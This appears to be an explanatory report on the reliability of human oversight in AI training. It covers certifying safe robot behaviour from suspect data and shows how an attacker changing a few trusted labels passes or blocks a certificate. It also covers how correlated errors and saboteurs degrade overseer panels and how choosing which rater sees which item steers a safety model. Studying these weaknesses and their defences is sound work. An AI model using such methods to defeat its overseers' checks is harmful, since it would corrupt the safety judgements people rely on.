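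At this level of strictness, the learner certified only four of the 15 main tasks. A certificate also covers only the training data, not the robot's behavior. On the swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the robot that imitated them had an average cost of 59, against a limit of 20.

The comparisons added little. A model trained only on the 200 trusted labels led to safe behaviour on 11 of the 15 tasks, compared with 12 for the full method. A developer with a few hundred labels that no attacker can alter might therefore do nearly as well without the suspect data, although the labels used for training couldn't also be used to certify the result. The benchmark's cost function supplied every judgement in these experiments, so the trusted labels contained no human error.

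### If the trusted labels are false too

The certificate depends only on those of the 200 trusted labels that fall inside the selected group, which numbered between 28 and 42 in the four certified tasks. Suppose 40% of the selected runs are unsafe, so that about 11 of the 28 checked runs are. An attacker who changes eight of those 11 labels to "safe", or 4% of all the trusted labels, leaves three, and the group passes. Blocking a certificate takes fewer changes. If two of the 28 runs are unsafe, two false "unsafe" labels bring the count to four, and the learner refuses to certify the group.

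Honest mistakes have milder effects, which depend on their direction. If the overseer mislabels a random 10% of the runs, a group that is 25% unsafe appears to be 30% unsafe, which only makes the learner too cautious. If the overseer misses a third of the unsafe runs and makes no other mistakes, a group that is 37.5% unsafe appears to be exactly at the 25% limit.

A cap on the number of false labels restores the guarantee, as a conservative cut does. If at most two of the 200 labels can be false, the learner adds two to its count of unsafe runs before applying the test. With 28 checked runs in the group, it can certify the group only if it finds at most one unsafe run. Without such a cap, the trusted labels need a further check, or someone has to vouch for them.

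### Asking several overseers

Suppose three overseers each judge whether 512 is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, the same rate as when one overseer with independent errors answers three times. With five overseers, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. Over the ten questions of a bisection, using three overseers instead of one raises the chance of an error-free search from 35% to 75%. Voting can also correct one overseer's persistent error if the others don't share it, which repeating the question to that overseer can't do.

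If all the overseers read the speed from the same gauge, and the gauge is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, whether there are three overseers or a hundred.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose each overseer is still wrong 10% of the time, but a shared fault misleads all of them in 5% of cases and the rest of their mistakes are independent. Three overseers then reach the wrong majority 5.8% of the time, and adding more overseers cannot bring this below 5%. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence, since a unanimous verdict from three overseers is wrong about once in 17 cases, compared with about once in 700 when all errors are independent.

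A saboteur on the panel does more damage than an ordinary careless member. If one of three overseers always lies, the majority is right only when both of the others are, so it is wrong 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a single honest overseer. With one saboteur among five, the error rate is 5.2%.

Raters may also misreport because they want the model to share their views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a finding that standard RLHF combines preferences much like a Borda count, an election in which voters rank the candidates and each rank earns points. A voter can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last. The incentive to misreport may depend on how raters can express their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when raters can misreport only which option they prefer,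 and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a voting rule under which nobody gains by lying. Such a rule doesn't protect against raters who truthfully prefer dangerous behaviour.

### Steering the result without a false label

Someone who controls which rater sees which item can influence a model even if every rater is honest. Suppose one rater is strict about medical advice and lenient about politics, and another is the reverse. If each judges an item on the topic they are strict about, they label both items unsafe. If they swap items, they label both safe, even though each rater still judges one item and each item still gets one judgement.

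Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested this with recorded judgements of chatbot safety. Each of 104 people rated three responses, and three people rated each response. The person assigning the work knew how the raters had judged 100 other items, but not how they would judge the new ones. When the assignments were chosen to raise the number of "unsafe" judgements, the trained model flagged 72.4% of new responses, up from 15.6%. Workloads, panel sizes and the balance of men and women stayed the same, so an audit of those figures would not have detected the manipulation.

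That was the largest effect. A different split of the same data gave an increase from 0% to 5%. Two tests with another set of judgements gave increases of about nine and six points, though the six-point increase could have been due to chance. Using hazard ratings of road videos from 48 people, Liu and colleagues could raise the share of clips the model flagged as highly hazardous by 12.5 points or lower it by 9.5.

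The choice of raters can change a panel's verdict even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* simulated majority votes by five raters on whether a response was harmful. Drawing the five only from the more consistent raters, instead of from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 prompts.

An organisation can limit this kind of steering by assigning some of the work at random, or by another rule that ignores past judgements, and letting the scheduler assign only the rest. In the road-video test, this narrowed the gap between the models steered up and those steered down without changing anyone's workload. Limiting how many items of each kind a rater may judge was less dependable because its effect varied from task to task.
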